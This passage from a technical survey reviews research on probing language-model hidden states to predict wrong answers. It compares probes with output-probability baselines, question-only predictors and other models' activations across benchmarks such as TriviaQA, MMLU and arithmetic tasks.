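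### The exact answer tokens

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied the errors that four models, versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, made in free-form answers on ten datasets. Most earlier probes had used the last token of the response, which may come well after the answer. For example, in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the word "Hartford" determines whether the response is correct.

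The "exact answer tokens" are the tokens that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct. In practice, another language model finds them, given a few examples, which adds to the computation the method needs.

They then fitted a separate probe at every layer and token position. In Mistral 7B Instruct, the AUROC was high just after the question, fell as the response began, and peaked at the exact answer tokens. It rose again near the end of the response but stayed below that peak. Middle and later layers usually worked best. The AUROCs for the two models trained to follow instructions were:

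| Error predictor | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, WinoBias | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, WinoBias | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the response | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Asking the model whether the exact answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
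| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe at the exact answer was the best predictor in every column. On TriviaQA, it beat the best untrained score by 0.10 for Mistral and 0.04 for Llama 3. Restricting the logits to the exact answer also improved the output scores, raising the AUROC for mathematics with Llama 3 from 0.75 to 0.89. Comparing a probe at the exact answer with logits from the whole response would therefore exaggerate the value of hidden states.

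The probe at the end of the question already reached 0.72 to 0.82. On TriviaQA with Mistral, it did better than the probe at the end of the response. Moving the probe from the end of the question to the exact answer added 0.06 to 0.23, a rough measure of how much the answer contributes beyond the difficulty of the question.

The largest gains over the output scores came on WinoBias, which tests whether a model can identify which of two people a pronoun refers to. Some of its sentences conflict with gender stereotypes, and a model that follows stereotypes would make most of its errors on those. A trained probe could then predict errors by detecting the conflict, without any information specific to the model's answer. The AUROC of at least 0.80 at the end of the question, before the model answers, is consistent with this explanation.

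### Types of error

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained probes to recognise each pattern from the hidden state behind a single answer, the one the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. Across the four models, the AUROCs were:

| Pattern in 30 samples | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Refuses at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
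| Right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| More than 10 different answers | 0.84–0.90 |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| The same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |

A single hidden state is a good indicator of how much the model's answers vary, which would otherwise take many samples to measure. It is much less useful for identifying questions to which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. A new signal would be most valuable for these errors, because repeated sampling makes the model look certain.

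### Right answers that the model rarely gives

In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 30 sampled answers. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 20 times and the right one 10 times. Choosing the most common answer would always fail, choosing at random would succeed a third of the time, and choosing with a perfect probe would always succeed.

The real probe improved accuracy on TriviaQA, WinoBias and mathematics. It made little difference on trivia questions that the model usually got right. Accuracy sometimes rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions that the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right, or where right and wrong answers were about equally common. Sorting questions into these groups requires knowing the correct answers, so the figures don't measure the gain a user would see across all questions.

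Orgad and colleagues interpret this as a gap between what a model encodes and what it outputs. They suggest that training a model to predict likely text may favour common answers over true ones. But the experiment shows only that hidden states differ between right and wrong answers, not that the hidden state contains the right answer when the model outputs a wrong one.

The experiment shows that the probe doesn't measure only the difficulty of the question. All 30 answers respond to the same question, so a probe that did would give them similar scores and couldn't be used to choose between them.

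### Every layer and every token

A probe at a fixed layer and token may work for one model and not for another. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, fitted separate probes at every layer for the first three and last three tokens of each response. On a set of questions about films, the best layers were in the middle of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B but near the end of Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral's best position was the first token of the response at layer 14. In each of the other two models, AUROC at that position was about 7 points out of 100 lower than at the model's own best position.

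Their method, ACT-ViT, avoids choosing a position by treating the hidden states like an image. Layers and tokens correspond to the rows and columns of pixels, and the activations at each position correspond to the colour values. It works in four steps:

1. Collect the hidden states for all layers and response tokens.
2. Shrink the grid by max-pooling, which combines neighbouring layers by keeping the largest value of each activation. The released version, as *ActMap* (2026) describes it, has eight groups of layers and 100 token positions.
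3. Multiply each position's activations by a matrix learned for that language model, which gives vectors of the same length for every model.
4. Divide the grid into patches and pass them to a small vision transformer, which predicts whether the answer is correct.

The pooling is necessary because the full grid is large. With 50 layers, 512 response tokens and 4,096 activations per position, it takes up about 0.2 gigabytes for a single answer.

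Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested ACT-ViT on 15 pairs of language model and dataset, and report that it consistently beat ordinary probes. It can also train on several language models at once, because only the matrix in step 3 is specific to each model. Once trained, it scores an answer in less than about 0.00001 seconds, not counting the time the language model takes to write the answer. The improvement over single-position probes supports using more than one position, but it doesn't show that ACT-ViT beats a trained predictor that uses only the output probabilities.

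ACT-ViT also needs enough examples to learn from its larger input, which may be why it did worse than a linear probe in Beigelman and Freiman's small CIFAR-100 test.

Simpler methods can also avoid choosing a token by hand. For each activation in nine middle layers, Sharma and colleagues compute the highest value and the 95th and 5th percentiles over all tokens in the response. They also compute those percentiles for the change from one layer to the next. These statistics don't depend on where in the response an unusual value occurs. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) instead trains the error predictor and the choice of tokens together.

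### During reasoning

Reasoning models write long solutions and often reach several intermediate answers before the final one. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a probe could predict from hidden states which intermediate answers were correct. They used six open models, including five trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. They divided each solution where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new attempt, then took the last layer's hidden state at the end of each part. The probe was a small neural network, and the best version was often linear.

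For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH (competition problems), 0.80 on AIME (harder competition problems) and 0.67 on KnowLogic (logic puzzles). For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUROC on AIME was above 0.9, but that test included only 104 intermediate answers from 25 problems, so the figure is imprecise.

Most of the probes were also well calibrated. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers with similar predicted probabilities and compares each group's average prediction with its accuracy. If the probe gives 100 answers a 0.80 probability of being correct and 76 are correct, the gap for that group is 0.04. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. It was 0.03 for the Llama model on MATH.

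The probe could also make predictions before the model reached an intermediate answer. On MATH, its accuracy was highest at the end of each part of the solution, at 79%. It was 14% lower a tenth of the way through and 10% lower halfway through. But about 77% of the intermediate answers in this dataset were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate as the probe at its best. The AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence that the probe is useful at the end of each part.

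Zhang and colleagues used the calibrated predictions to stop the Llama model early, at the first intermediate answer whose predicted probability of being correct passed a threshold. On MATH, a threshold of 0.9 kept accuracy at 88.6% and cut token use by 19%. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 cut token use by 24% and reduced accuracy to 88.2%. At a similar solution length, accuracy was 87.4% with the probe and about 82.5% when the model stopped after a fixed number of intermediate answers.

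Stopping after a fixed number of answers is a weak baseline because it ignores what the model has written. A stronger baseline would use only the model's output, stopping when the model reached the same answer twice or when the answer's tokens had high probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a probe to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a related model without training on long reasoning, and this probe did much worse. They take this as a sign that reasoning training strengthens the information about correctness. But the two models wrote different solutions, so the probes also had different errors to detect.

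### Decoding the true result

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, used a simpler task to examine what a probe might be detecting. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to add two three-digit numbers with a total below 1,000. They recorded the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model wrote the result, and looked at the first digit of the sum because nearly all errors affected it.

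One probe was trained to decode the digit that the model was about to write, and another to decode the correct digit. For 327 + 471, the correct first digit is 7. If the first probe decodes 8 and the second decodes 7, the disagreement signals an error.

One version of the probes was based on a pattern in the hidden states. When Sun and colleagues plotted them, the digits were arranged roughly in a circle in the later layers. Their "circular" probe learns two weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, which turn the hidden state h into a point on a plane. The angle θ of that point gives the digit:

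θ = atan2(w₁ · h, w₂ · h)

digit = 10θ/2π.

For example, an angle of 144 degrees is two-fifths of a full turn and represents the digit 4. An ordinary linear probe that predicted the digit as a single number failed at every layer.

Circular probes and more flexible ones could decode both the model's output and the true result from the last layers with over 90% accuracy. Sun and colleagues used a set of 800 sums with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the true-result probe was often right when the model was wrong. They tested several ways of detecting errors, including checking whether the two probes agreed and training a single classifier to predict whether the output was right. Most of these methods were over 90% accurate, and some approached 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

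The true-result probe might have learned to do the addition itself. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained other probes to decode the digits of the two original numbers from layer 5, and these were 88–100% accurate. If the true-result probe could add, it should have decoded the correct sum at that layer too, but it succeeded only in deeper layers.

This makes it unlikely that the probes computed the answers entirely by themselves, but it doesn't prove that the model had computed the correct answer and then didn't output it. Later layers may contain partial results that a probe can combine more easily than the original digits. Sun and colleagues similarly suggest that the probe refines partial, noisy information that the model's output layer fails to use.

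The true-result probe is a class probe, like those that Chen and colleagues attached to image classifiers. In both cases, some of the probe's success may come from its own training on fresh labels (here, the correct sums) rather than from the model's training. Sun and colleagues also did not compare the probe with the probability that the model gave to its chosen digit, which might have been low for many of the errors.

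The balanced test makes the method look more practical than it would be on ordinary sums. Gemma got only 1.04% of about 320,000 sums wrong. A detector that caught 95% of errors and wrongly flagged 5% of correct answers would flag about 3,200 errors and 15,800 correct answers, so only about one warning in six would indicate a real error.

Without further training, the probes were also about 85% accurate on sums within longer solutions to school mathematics problems, when the model wrote each step as an equation. Sun and colleagues then asked the model to redo the steps that one detector flagged, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were right. With the best prompts, the model corrected only 11.8% of the errors, or about 21 steps, and left all 22 correct steps unchanged.

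### Hard questions and wrong answers

A high AUROC alone doesn't show whether a probe detects wrong answers or hard questions. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, getting the first wrong nine times and the second wrong once. A predictor that assigns an error score of 0.9 to every answer to the first question and 0.1 to every answer to the second has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 answers, even though it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score.

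Sharma and colleagues therefore also report a "within-question" AUROC, which compares only answers to the same question. In this example it is 0.5, because the predictor gives all ten answers to a question the same score. Any predictor that uses only the hidden state at the end of the question must also get 0.5. Such a predictor can still help send hard questions to a better model, but it can't help choose among sampled answers.

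The way researchers divide the data can make the problem worse. If answers to the same question appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can learn which questions the model tends to get wrong and recognise them during testing. Sharma and colleagues put all the answers to a question in the same set, and they note that the released code for HARP, a competing method, does not do this.

Position in the text can be a strong cue to an error. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. A score based only on where the object first appeared in the caption, without using the image or the caption's meaning, did about as well as established white-box detectors. For some models it was the best or second-best method. Many of the white-box scores were also highly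 correlated with position, so they may have been measuring it indirectly.

The same could be true of intermediate answers in a long solution. If a model usually corrects its mistakes, later answers will be right more often, and a probe could score well by estimating how far the solution has progressed. Testing a predictor that uses only the number of previous answers would show how much of the AUROC progress alone can explain.

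The lead over output scores is also hard to interpret because, as in the *Grad Detect* experiments, the output scores were not trained to predict errors. Orgad and colleagues' lead of 0.04 on TriviaQA with Llama 3 is small enough that a linear classifier trained on the probabilities of the exact answer tokens might match it.

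## Experiments that control for outputs and for cues in the question

A probe on hidden states may predict errors well only because it picks up information already visible in the output, or because it detects hard questions or benchmark quirks that correlate with errors. To test the first explanation, researchers train a strong predictor on the outputs and check whether adding hidden states improves it. To test the second, they try to predict errors from the question alone, or compare right and wrong answers to the same question.

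Hidden states usually still help predict errors under these controls, but much less than a probe's AUROC alone suggests. When the comparison included five kinds of output information, hidden states raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.060.

### Three levels of access

Liu and colleagues ran an early test in which the output predictor also learned from labelled answers. They trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, with three levels of access to the base model:

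- The grey-box predictor used the probabilities and entropies of the tokens.
- The white-box predictor also used the base model's hidden activations.
- The black-box predictor used the same kinds of features, but from a different open model that read the question and the base model's answer.

The tasks were TriviaQA, questions about a given passage (CoQA), translation (WMT 2014) and multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU). The AUROCs were:

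| Task | Base model | Grey-box | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Gemma 7B | 0.866 | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 2 7B | 0.811 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.861 | 0.874 | 0.843 |
| CoQA | Gemma 7B | 0.737 | 0.762 | 0.737 |
| CoQA | Llama 2 7B | 0.667 | 0.807 | 0.848 |
| CoQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.737 | 0.769 | 0.745 |
| WMT 2014 | Gemma 7B | 0.829 | 0.855 | 0.863 |
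| WMT 2014 | Llama 2 7B | 0.724 | 0.779 | 0.792 |
| WMT 2014 | Llama 3 8B | 0.724 | 0.745 | 0.700 |
| MMLU | Gemma 7B | 0.776 | 0.833 | 0.765 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 0.698 | 0.719 | 0.732 |
| MMLU | Llama 3 8B | 0.793 | 0.830 | 0.766 |

The white-box predictor beat the grey-box one in all 12 comparisons, by 0.013 to 0.057 for Gemma and Llama 3 and by up to 0.140 for Llama 2. Training on the outputs helped less than it had for image classifiers, since the grey-box predictor usually beat the best untrained score by less than 0.02.

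The grey-box predictor did not receive the text of the question or the answer, though, and hidden states encode both. The black-box results suggest that this omission matters. For Llama 2, the black-box predictor, which used Gemma's activations, did better than the white-box predictor on all four tasks. Its lead over the grey-box predictor can only have come from the text and from knowledge about it encoded in Gemma. The text can also help merely because of how answers were scored. On TriviaQA and CoQA, an answer counted as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer, so features such as its length could affect the label directly.

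Some of the gain was also specific to the dataset. When Liu and colleagues trained the predictors on one of the two question-answering sets and tested them on the other, the white-box lead for Gemma and Llama 3 fell from 0.013–0.032 to 0–0.011. The lead for Llama 2 was larger and hardly shrank.

### Five blocks of output information

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a much broader output baseline, which included the text. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two cybersecurity tasks.

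In the "open-ended recall" task, the model read the name and description of an attack technique or a software weakness and had to give its code in one of two public catalogues, ATT&CK and CWE. An answer was an error if it contained a code that does not exist. A real but wrong code counted as correct, so the task measures how often the model invents codes rather than its overall accuracy. The other task used multiple-choice questions with four options.

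The baseline had five blocks of information:

| Block | Open-ended recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer identity | Codes in the answer | Chosen letter |
| Surface form | Length, layout, number and position of codes | Length of the options, shared words |
| Text | Full response | Text of the chosen option |
| Generation and sampling | Token probabilities, entropy, agreement among repeated answers, stated confidence | Probabilities of the four letters, entropy, agreement among repeated answers |
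| Prompt | Prompt text and type of task | Question and all four options |

The last block means that the baseline also controls for some cues in the question.

Li and colleagues combined the blocks by "stacking", which trains one predictor on the scores of others:

1. Train a separate logistic regression on each block to predict errors. This gives five scores for every answer.
2. Train another logistic regression to combine the five scores. This is the output baseline.
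3. Train a logistic regression on the hidden state from a layer about 70% of the way through the model, which gives a sixth score.
4. Train the combining model again with all six scores.
5. Compare the two combined predictors on prompts left out of their training.

In steps 2 and 4, the combining model is trained on the individual predictors' scores for answers that those predictors were not trained on. Chen and colleagues did not take this precaution with their image classifiers. The whole procedure is a form of conditional probing that measures performance by AUROC.

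| Base model and task | Output baseline | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |

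All four intervals lie above zero, so the hidden states added information, but the probe's score was a poor guide to how much. The probe scored 0.91 to 0.94 on recall, where it added almost nothing, and 0.79 to 0.83 on multiple choice, where it added far more.

Llama's gain of 0.0596 was partly due to an incomplete baseline. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen usually gave just a letter, but Llama wrote an explanation with a median length of 886 characters. The baseline included only the text of the option Llama chose. Adding the full response raised the baseline to 0.7689 and cut the gain to 0.0387, so about a third of the gain attributed to the hidden states was available from the visible text.

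Removing information from the baseline increased the gain from hidden states. Without the generation and sampling block, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell to 0.568 and the gain rose to 0.257, although the combined predictor got worse. A large gain can therefore reflect a weak baseline.

Stacking can also lose information. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the generation and sampling block alone reached 0.8256, while the full baseline reached 0.8198. The gain from hidden states is 0.023 over that block, compared with 0.029 over the full baseline. Li and colleagues accepted a baseline up to 0.02 worse than its best block, but they added a stricter check that required the lower end of the gain's interval to exceed 0.02. Only Llama's multiple-choice result passed, both with and without the full response in the baseline. The lower end for Qwen's multiple-choice result was 0.0189, just below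 the threshold.

Even the gain that passed may come partly from information in the visible text. Li and colleagues represented text with TF-IDF, which counts words and short phrases and gives more weight to rarer ones. A predictor that uses these counts can detect hesitant wording but not whether Llama's explanation makes sense. Replacing TF-IDF with a language model that processes the same explanation might reduce the gain further.

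The design could also underestimate how much the hidden states help predict errors, because they enter the combined predictor as a single score. If one activation signals an error only when the model gives its answer a high probability, the combined predictor can't learn this, since it never receives the activation itself.

A small gain also doesn't mean the hidden states contain little information about errors, because controlling for outputs removes every internal signal that appears in the model's answer. This control is right for deciding whether activations are worth recording, but it can hide a signal that matters for understanding how the model works.

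### The ceiling on the gain

On recall, the output baseline for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.9889, so the hidden states could improve on it by at most 0.0111, which is too little to pass the stricter check.

As a share of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score, the gains from hidden states were about as large on recall as on multiple choice. For recall, the share is 14% for both Qwen and Llama. For multiple choice, with the full response in the baseline, it is 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama. The raw gains, by contrast, differ by a factor of ten or more. A perfect score may be out of reach on either task, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

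The recall baseline was so strong largely because of how the task defined errors. Whether a code exists depends only on the code, and a predictor that has seen an invented code in training can recognise it. Li and colleagues kept the prompts in the training and test sets separate, but the same codes could appear in both. For Qwen, the codes alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826.

They tried to separate the codes as well, but 99% of the answers were linked to one another through shared prompts or codes, which made a clean split impossible. As a partial substitute, they divided the codes into five groups and tested the predictors on a group left out of training. The output baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain from hidden states rose to 0.0285, close to Qwen's gain on multiple choice. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the main result, because the labels and hidden states covered only the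 codes in one group. They still suggest that the tiny gain on recall was due more to repeated codes than to uninformative hidden states.

Overlap between training and test data can also inflate a probe's score. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues turned each of Qwen's codes into a short statement that the code exists and recorded the hidden state for that statement. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but its gain over the outputs rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043. About 94% of the test statements had also appeared in the training data.

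### Predicting errors from the question alone

Hidden states contain a great deal of information about the question, and some of it predicts errors for any model. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe several such cues in popular datasets:

- **Subject.** If a model knows more about science than about history, a probe can do well by recognising history questions.
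- **Type of question.** A guess at a yes-no question is right half the time. On Mintaka, a set of trivia questions, Llama 3 8B got 73% of the yes-no questions right but only 40% of those with a numerical answer.
- **Incomplete answer keys.** One question asks for Daniel Bernoulli's field, and the key accepts only "physics". A model that answers "mathematics" is also right but gets marked wrong. A probe can then learn that questions about people's fields tend to produce "errors".
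- **Time.** Questions such as how old Barack Obama is have answers that change after the model's training ends.

Since nobody can list every such cue, Seo and colleagues measured their combined effect with a question-only predictor. They passed each question through Sentence-BERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and trained a small classifier on its output to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. They assumed that an encoder this small can identify a question's subject and type but stores few facts, and that it contains no information about which facts Llama has learned.

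The question-only AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on all six datasets. Earlier studies had reported scores above 0.80 for hidden-state probes on datasets like these, so cues in the question could account for much of the probes' success.

Seo and colleagues then subtracted the question-only AUROC from the probe's AUROC and attributed the difference to what the model "knows" about its own knowledge. ParaRel, a collection of simple factual questions, shows how this works. Its questions fall into 31 domains, such as people's fields of work, and Llama's accuracy differs widely between them. Seo and colleagues tested the predictors once on familiar domains and once on domains that were absent from the training data:

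| Predictor on ParaRel | Familiar domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.826 | 0.576 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.888 | 0.703 |
| Difference | 0.062 | 0.128 |

On familiar domains, a question-only predictor with no access to Llama scored just 0.062 lower in AUROC than the probe. On new domains both did much worse, but the difference between them doubled. Seo and colleagues conclude that the probe makes more use of information about the model when question cues are less helpful. A simpler explanation is that AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the probe had less room to improve on the question-only score on familiar domains. It closed 35% of the distance between that score and a perfect one on familiar domains and 30% on new ones, so its relative contribution hardly changed.

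Subtraction also assumes that the two sources of information don't overlap, a weakness that conditional probing was designed to avoid. For most of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested on TriviaQA, subtraction would give the hidden states a negative contribution.

The method can remove too much. If a model's hidden states represent that it has little knowledge of history, this is information about the model itself, but a question-only predictor can learn the same pattern from past errors, so subtraction will remove it. The method can also remove too little. A small encoder may lack information about which people are famous, so a probe that measures fame would appear to detect the model's knowledge, even though a better-informed reader could judge fame from the question alone.

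Output probabilities were more useful on new domains than on familiar ones. Seo and colleagues instructed Llama to answer in one word, then averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. This average scored only 0.692 on familiar ParaRel domains, far below the probe, but 0.731 on new domains, where the probe scored 0.703. Combining the two raised the score on new domains to 0.761.

### Answers written into the prompt

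The wording of a benchmark's answers can also reveal the label. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examines six datasets for detecting false statements by language models. In four of them, the prompt contains ready-made correct and false answers, which the detector has to tell apart. A probe can then succeed by detecting differences in style between the two.

To measure this problem, they built a text-only baseline that compares the words of the false answer with those of the reference answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, where ChatGPT generated the answer pairs, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They flag a detector's result as a likely artefact if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the baseline's.

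The rule shows that a benchmark can't separate good detectors from those that rely on surface text, but not which kind a particular detector is. Two predictors can have the same AUROC for different reasons, and the baseline, unlike a real detector, has access to the reference answer. A more direct test used DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, which applies logistic regression to the differences between hidden states at four of the model's upper layers. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval with the ready-made answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

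Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detectors on Llama 3.3 70B, and then the leading ones on 11 more models. They conclude that only DRIFT and SAPLMA, the early probe for true and false statements, were consistently better than chance on TruthfulQA and HaluBench. Both learn from labelled examples. The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
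| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Classifier trained on token probabilities | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Agreement among 10 sampled answers | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Text-only baseline | 0.69 | 0.77 | none |

HaluBench covers questions from several fields, and RAGTruth tests whether answers are faithful to retrieved documents. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the answers in both as freely generated. On HaluBench, both probes scored 0.88 on average over 12 models. They beat the classifier trained on token probabilities by about 0.15, a much larger lead than Li and colleagues found. But that classifier used only summary statistics of the probabilities and no text, so its weakness may explain part of the larger lead.

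The evidence on TruthfulQA is weaker, because DRIFT's lead of 0.04 over the text-only baseline falls within the margin that Hussain and Kantarcioglu use to flag artefacts. On RAGTruth, the two probes did no better than chance, which suggests that unfaithfulness to a document may affect the activations differently from factual mistakes, or not in any way these probes can detect.

*PARALLAX* reports some figures inconsistently, which makes the details less certain. It gives the text-only baseline on HaluBench as 0.77 in the main results but about 0.50 in a diagram, so the probes' lead over that baseline could be 0.14 or 0.41. It also states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its results list one at 0.78. The drop on HaluEval when the model wrote its own answers does not depend on these figures.

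### Two answers to the same question

The within-question comparison, which Sharma and colleagues also used, pairs a right answer with a wrong answer to the same question. The subject, difficulty and wording of the question are the same for both, so a probe has to use something that differs between the answers. The within-question score is the share of pairs in which the probe rates the correct answer higher, and chance is 50%.

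The comparison leaves out every question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, including those where it repeats the same mistake in every sample. It also removes real information about which questions the model can answer.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) used both across-question and within-question tests. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. Kirin's main model was Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times, so a probe can use hidden states from every pass.

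Quirks in the set-up of earlier versions of the experiments made the results hard to interpret. The probe read each solution up to the line headed "FINAL ANSWER", but an audit of 1,557 answers to logic questions showed that 56% stated the correct conclusion before that line. The probe could therefore have been checking a stated answer instead of predicting one. On GSM8K, a short limit on length produced many of the errors. 61% of the answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, while 94% of the answers that a program could read were correct with a limit of 448.

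Kirin therefore generated new logic questions. Each gave some facts and rules, such as "If the engine starts, then it is raining", and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The model answered each question four times. The probe used hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the solution, and Kirin left out solutions that had stated an answer by then.

On 599 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a classifier trained on the probabilities of the same tokens. The difficulty of the questions could explain much of this gain, since a predictor that used only the number of reasoning steps a question requires and the length of its prompt reached 0.686.

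To test this properly, Kirin generated 1,164 more questions and fixed the analysis in advance. This time the baseline included six facts about each question: the length of the prompt, the number of reasoning steps, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. The results were:

| Predictor | AUROC across questions | Within-question score |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and question facts | 0.681 | 52% |
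| Hidden states | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both | 0.734 | 69% |

Across questions, hidden states raised AUROC by 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109), so the true gain may be zero. Within questions, they did better than chance, with an interval from 64% to 83%, so the probe detects more than question difficulty. That result is based on only 73 pairs from 43 questions. A later check on all 237 available pairs gave 71%.

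The difficulty control may have removed some real information. One of its six facts is the correct option, which would be unknown for a new question. Kirin found that the hidden states already contain this information after 48 tokens. If the probe predicts errors partly by decoding the correct option, as in the arithmetic experiments of Sun and colleagues, giving the baseline that option will hide this part of the probe's contribution.

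Fixing the question does not control for the visible text of the solution. A simple TF-IDF classifier that read the same 48 tokens scored 75% within questions, slightly better than the probe. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned for this task, scored 72%. On the original 599 questions, the probe beat DeBERTa within questions by about 10 percentage points, but Kirin treats that comparison as descriptive only.

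In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong solution stated its answer earlier than the correct one. The probe scored 76% on those pairs and only 52% on the rest, so it may mainly have detected that the model was about to answer too soon. The first words of a solution can also show this, so these predictors may have relied on the same signal.

The within-question result may not extend beyond this task and model. On GSM8K, the probe rated the correct answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs, and on a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, in 57% of 102 pairs. Neither result is clearly different from chance. Kirin also tested whether the early probe could help decide when to withhold an answer. Once the model had finished several answers to the same question, adding the probe did not measurably improve a baseline that already used how much those answers agreed.

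## Experiments that swap in another model's activations

If a language model's activations contain private information about its errors, a predictor that uses them should outperform one that uses another model's activations for the same question. Experiments that make this swap have mostly found no advantage on full test sets. The main positive result is a small advantage on factual questions where two models disagree, and part of that advantage may come from how the researchers selected those questions.

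### What counts as private

Anyone with the input and the weights can recompute the activations, so calling information in them "private" can only mean that it is easier to extract from the activations than from some other source. Whether it counts as private therefore depends on the source chosen for comparison.

Research on introspection in language models uses a similar test, described in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). Researchers train one model to predict its own behaviour and train a second model on the same data to predict the first model's behaviour. If the first model is more accurate, this suggests that it can use something about itself that the second can't. Binder and colleagues found such an advantage when models predicted their behaviour in hypothetical situations. *Would this change your answer?* reports no advantage for Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, and *Agentic Large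 Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the evidence mixed.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) summarises a stricter criterion proposed by Song and colleagues, which requires the model to beat any method that uses the same amount of compute or less, not just one other model. A text encoder that reads the question is one such method, and in the TriviaQA experiments of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues it beat the hidden states of five of the six models.

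Comparing a model with only one other model can also mislead because some models are better at predicting errors in general. If Qwen predicts its own errors better than Llama predicts them, Qwen may be the better predictor overall. A fair test needs both models to predict both sets of errors.

### Two large models predicting each other's errors

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran this test with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, which have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per layer. Both models wrote free-form answers to MMLU's exam questions, and another language model graded them against the correct answers. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 graded examples to predict whether a given model's answer was correct by replying "yes" or "no". The predictor's score is the probability it assigns to "yes". One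 version of the predictor received the question and the answer, and the other received only the question.

The AUROCs on about 3,500 test questions were:

| Model whose errors are predicted | Predictor | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

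Qwen was the better predictor in every comparison, including those about Llama's errors. For the comparisons in which the answer was shown, Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead to greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5% of the MMLU questions correctly and Llama answered 78.3%. They conclude that a model has little or no special information about its own correctness.

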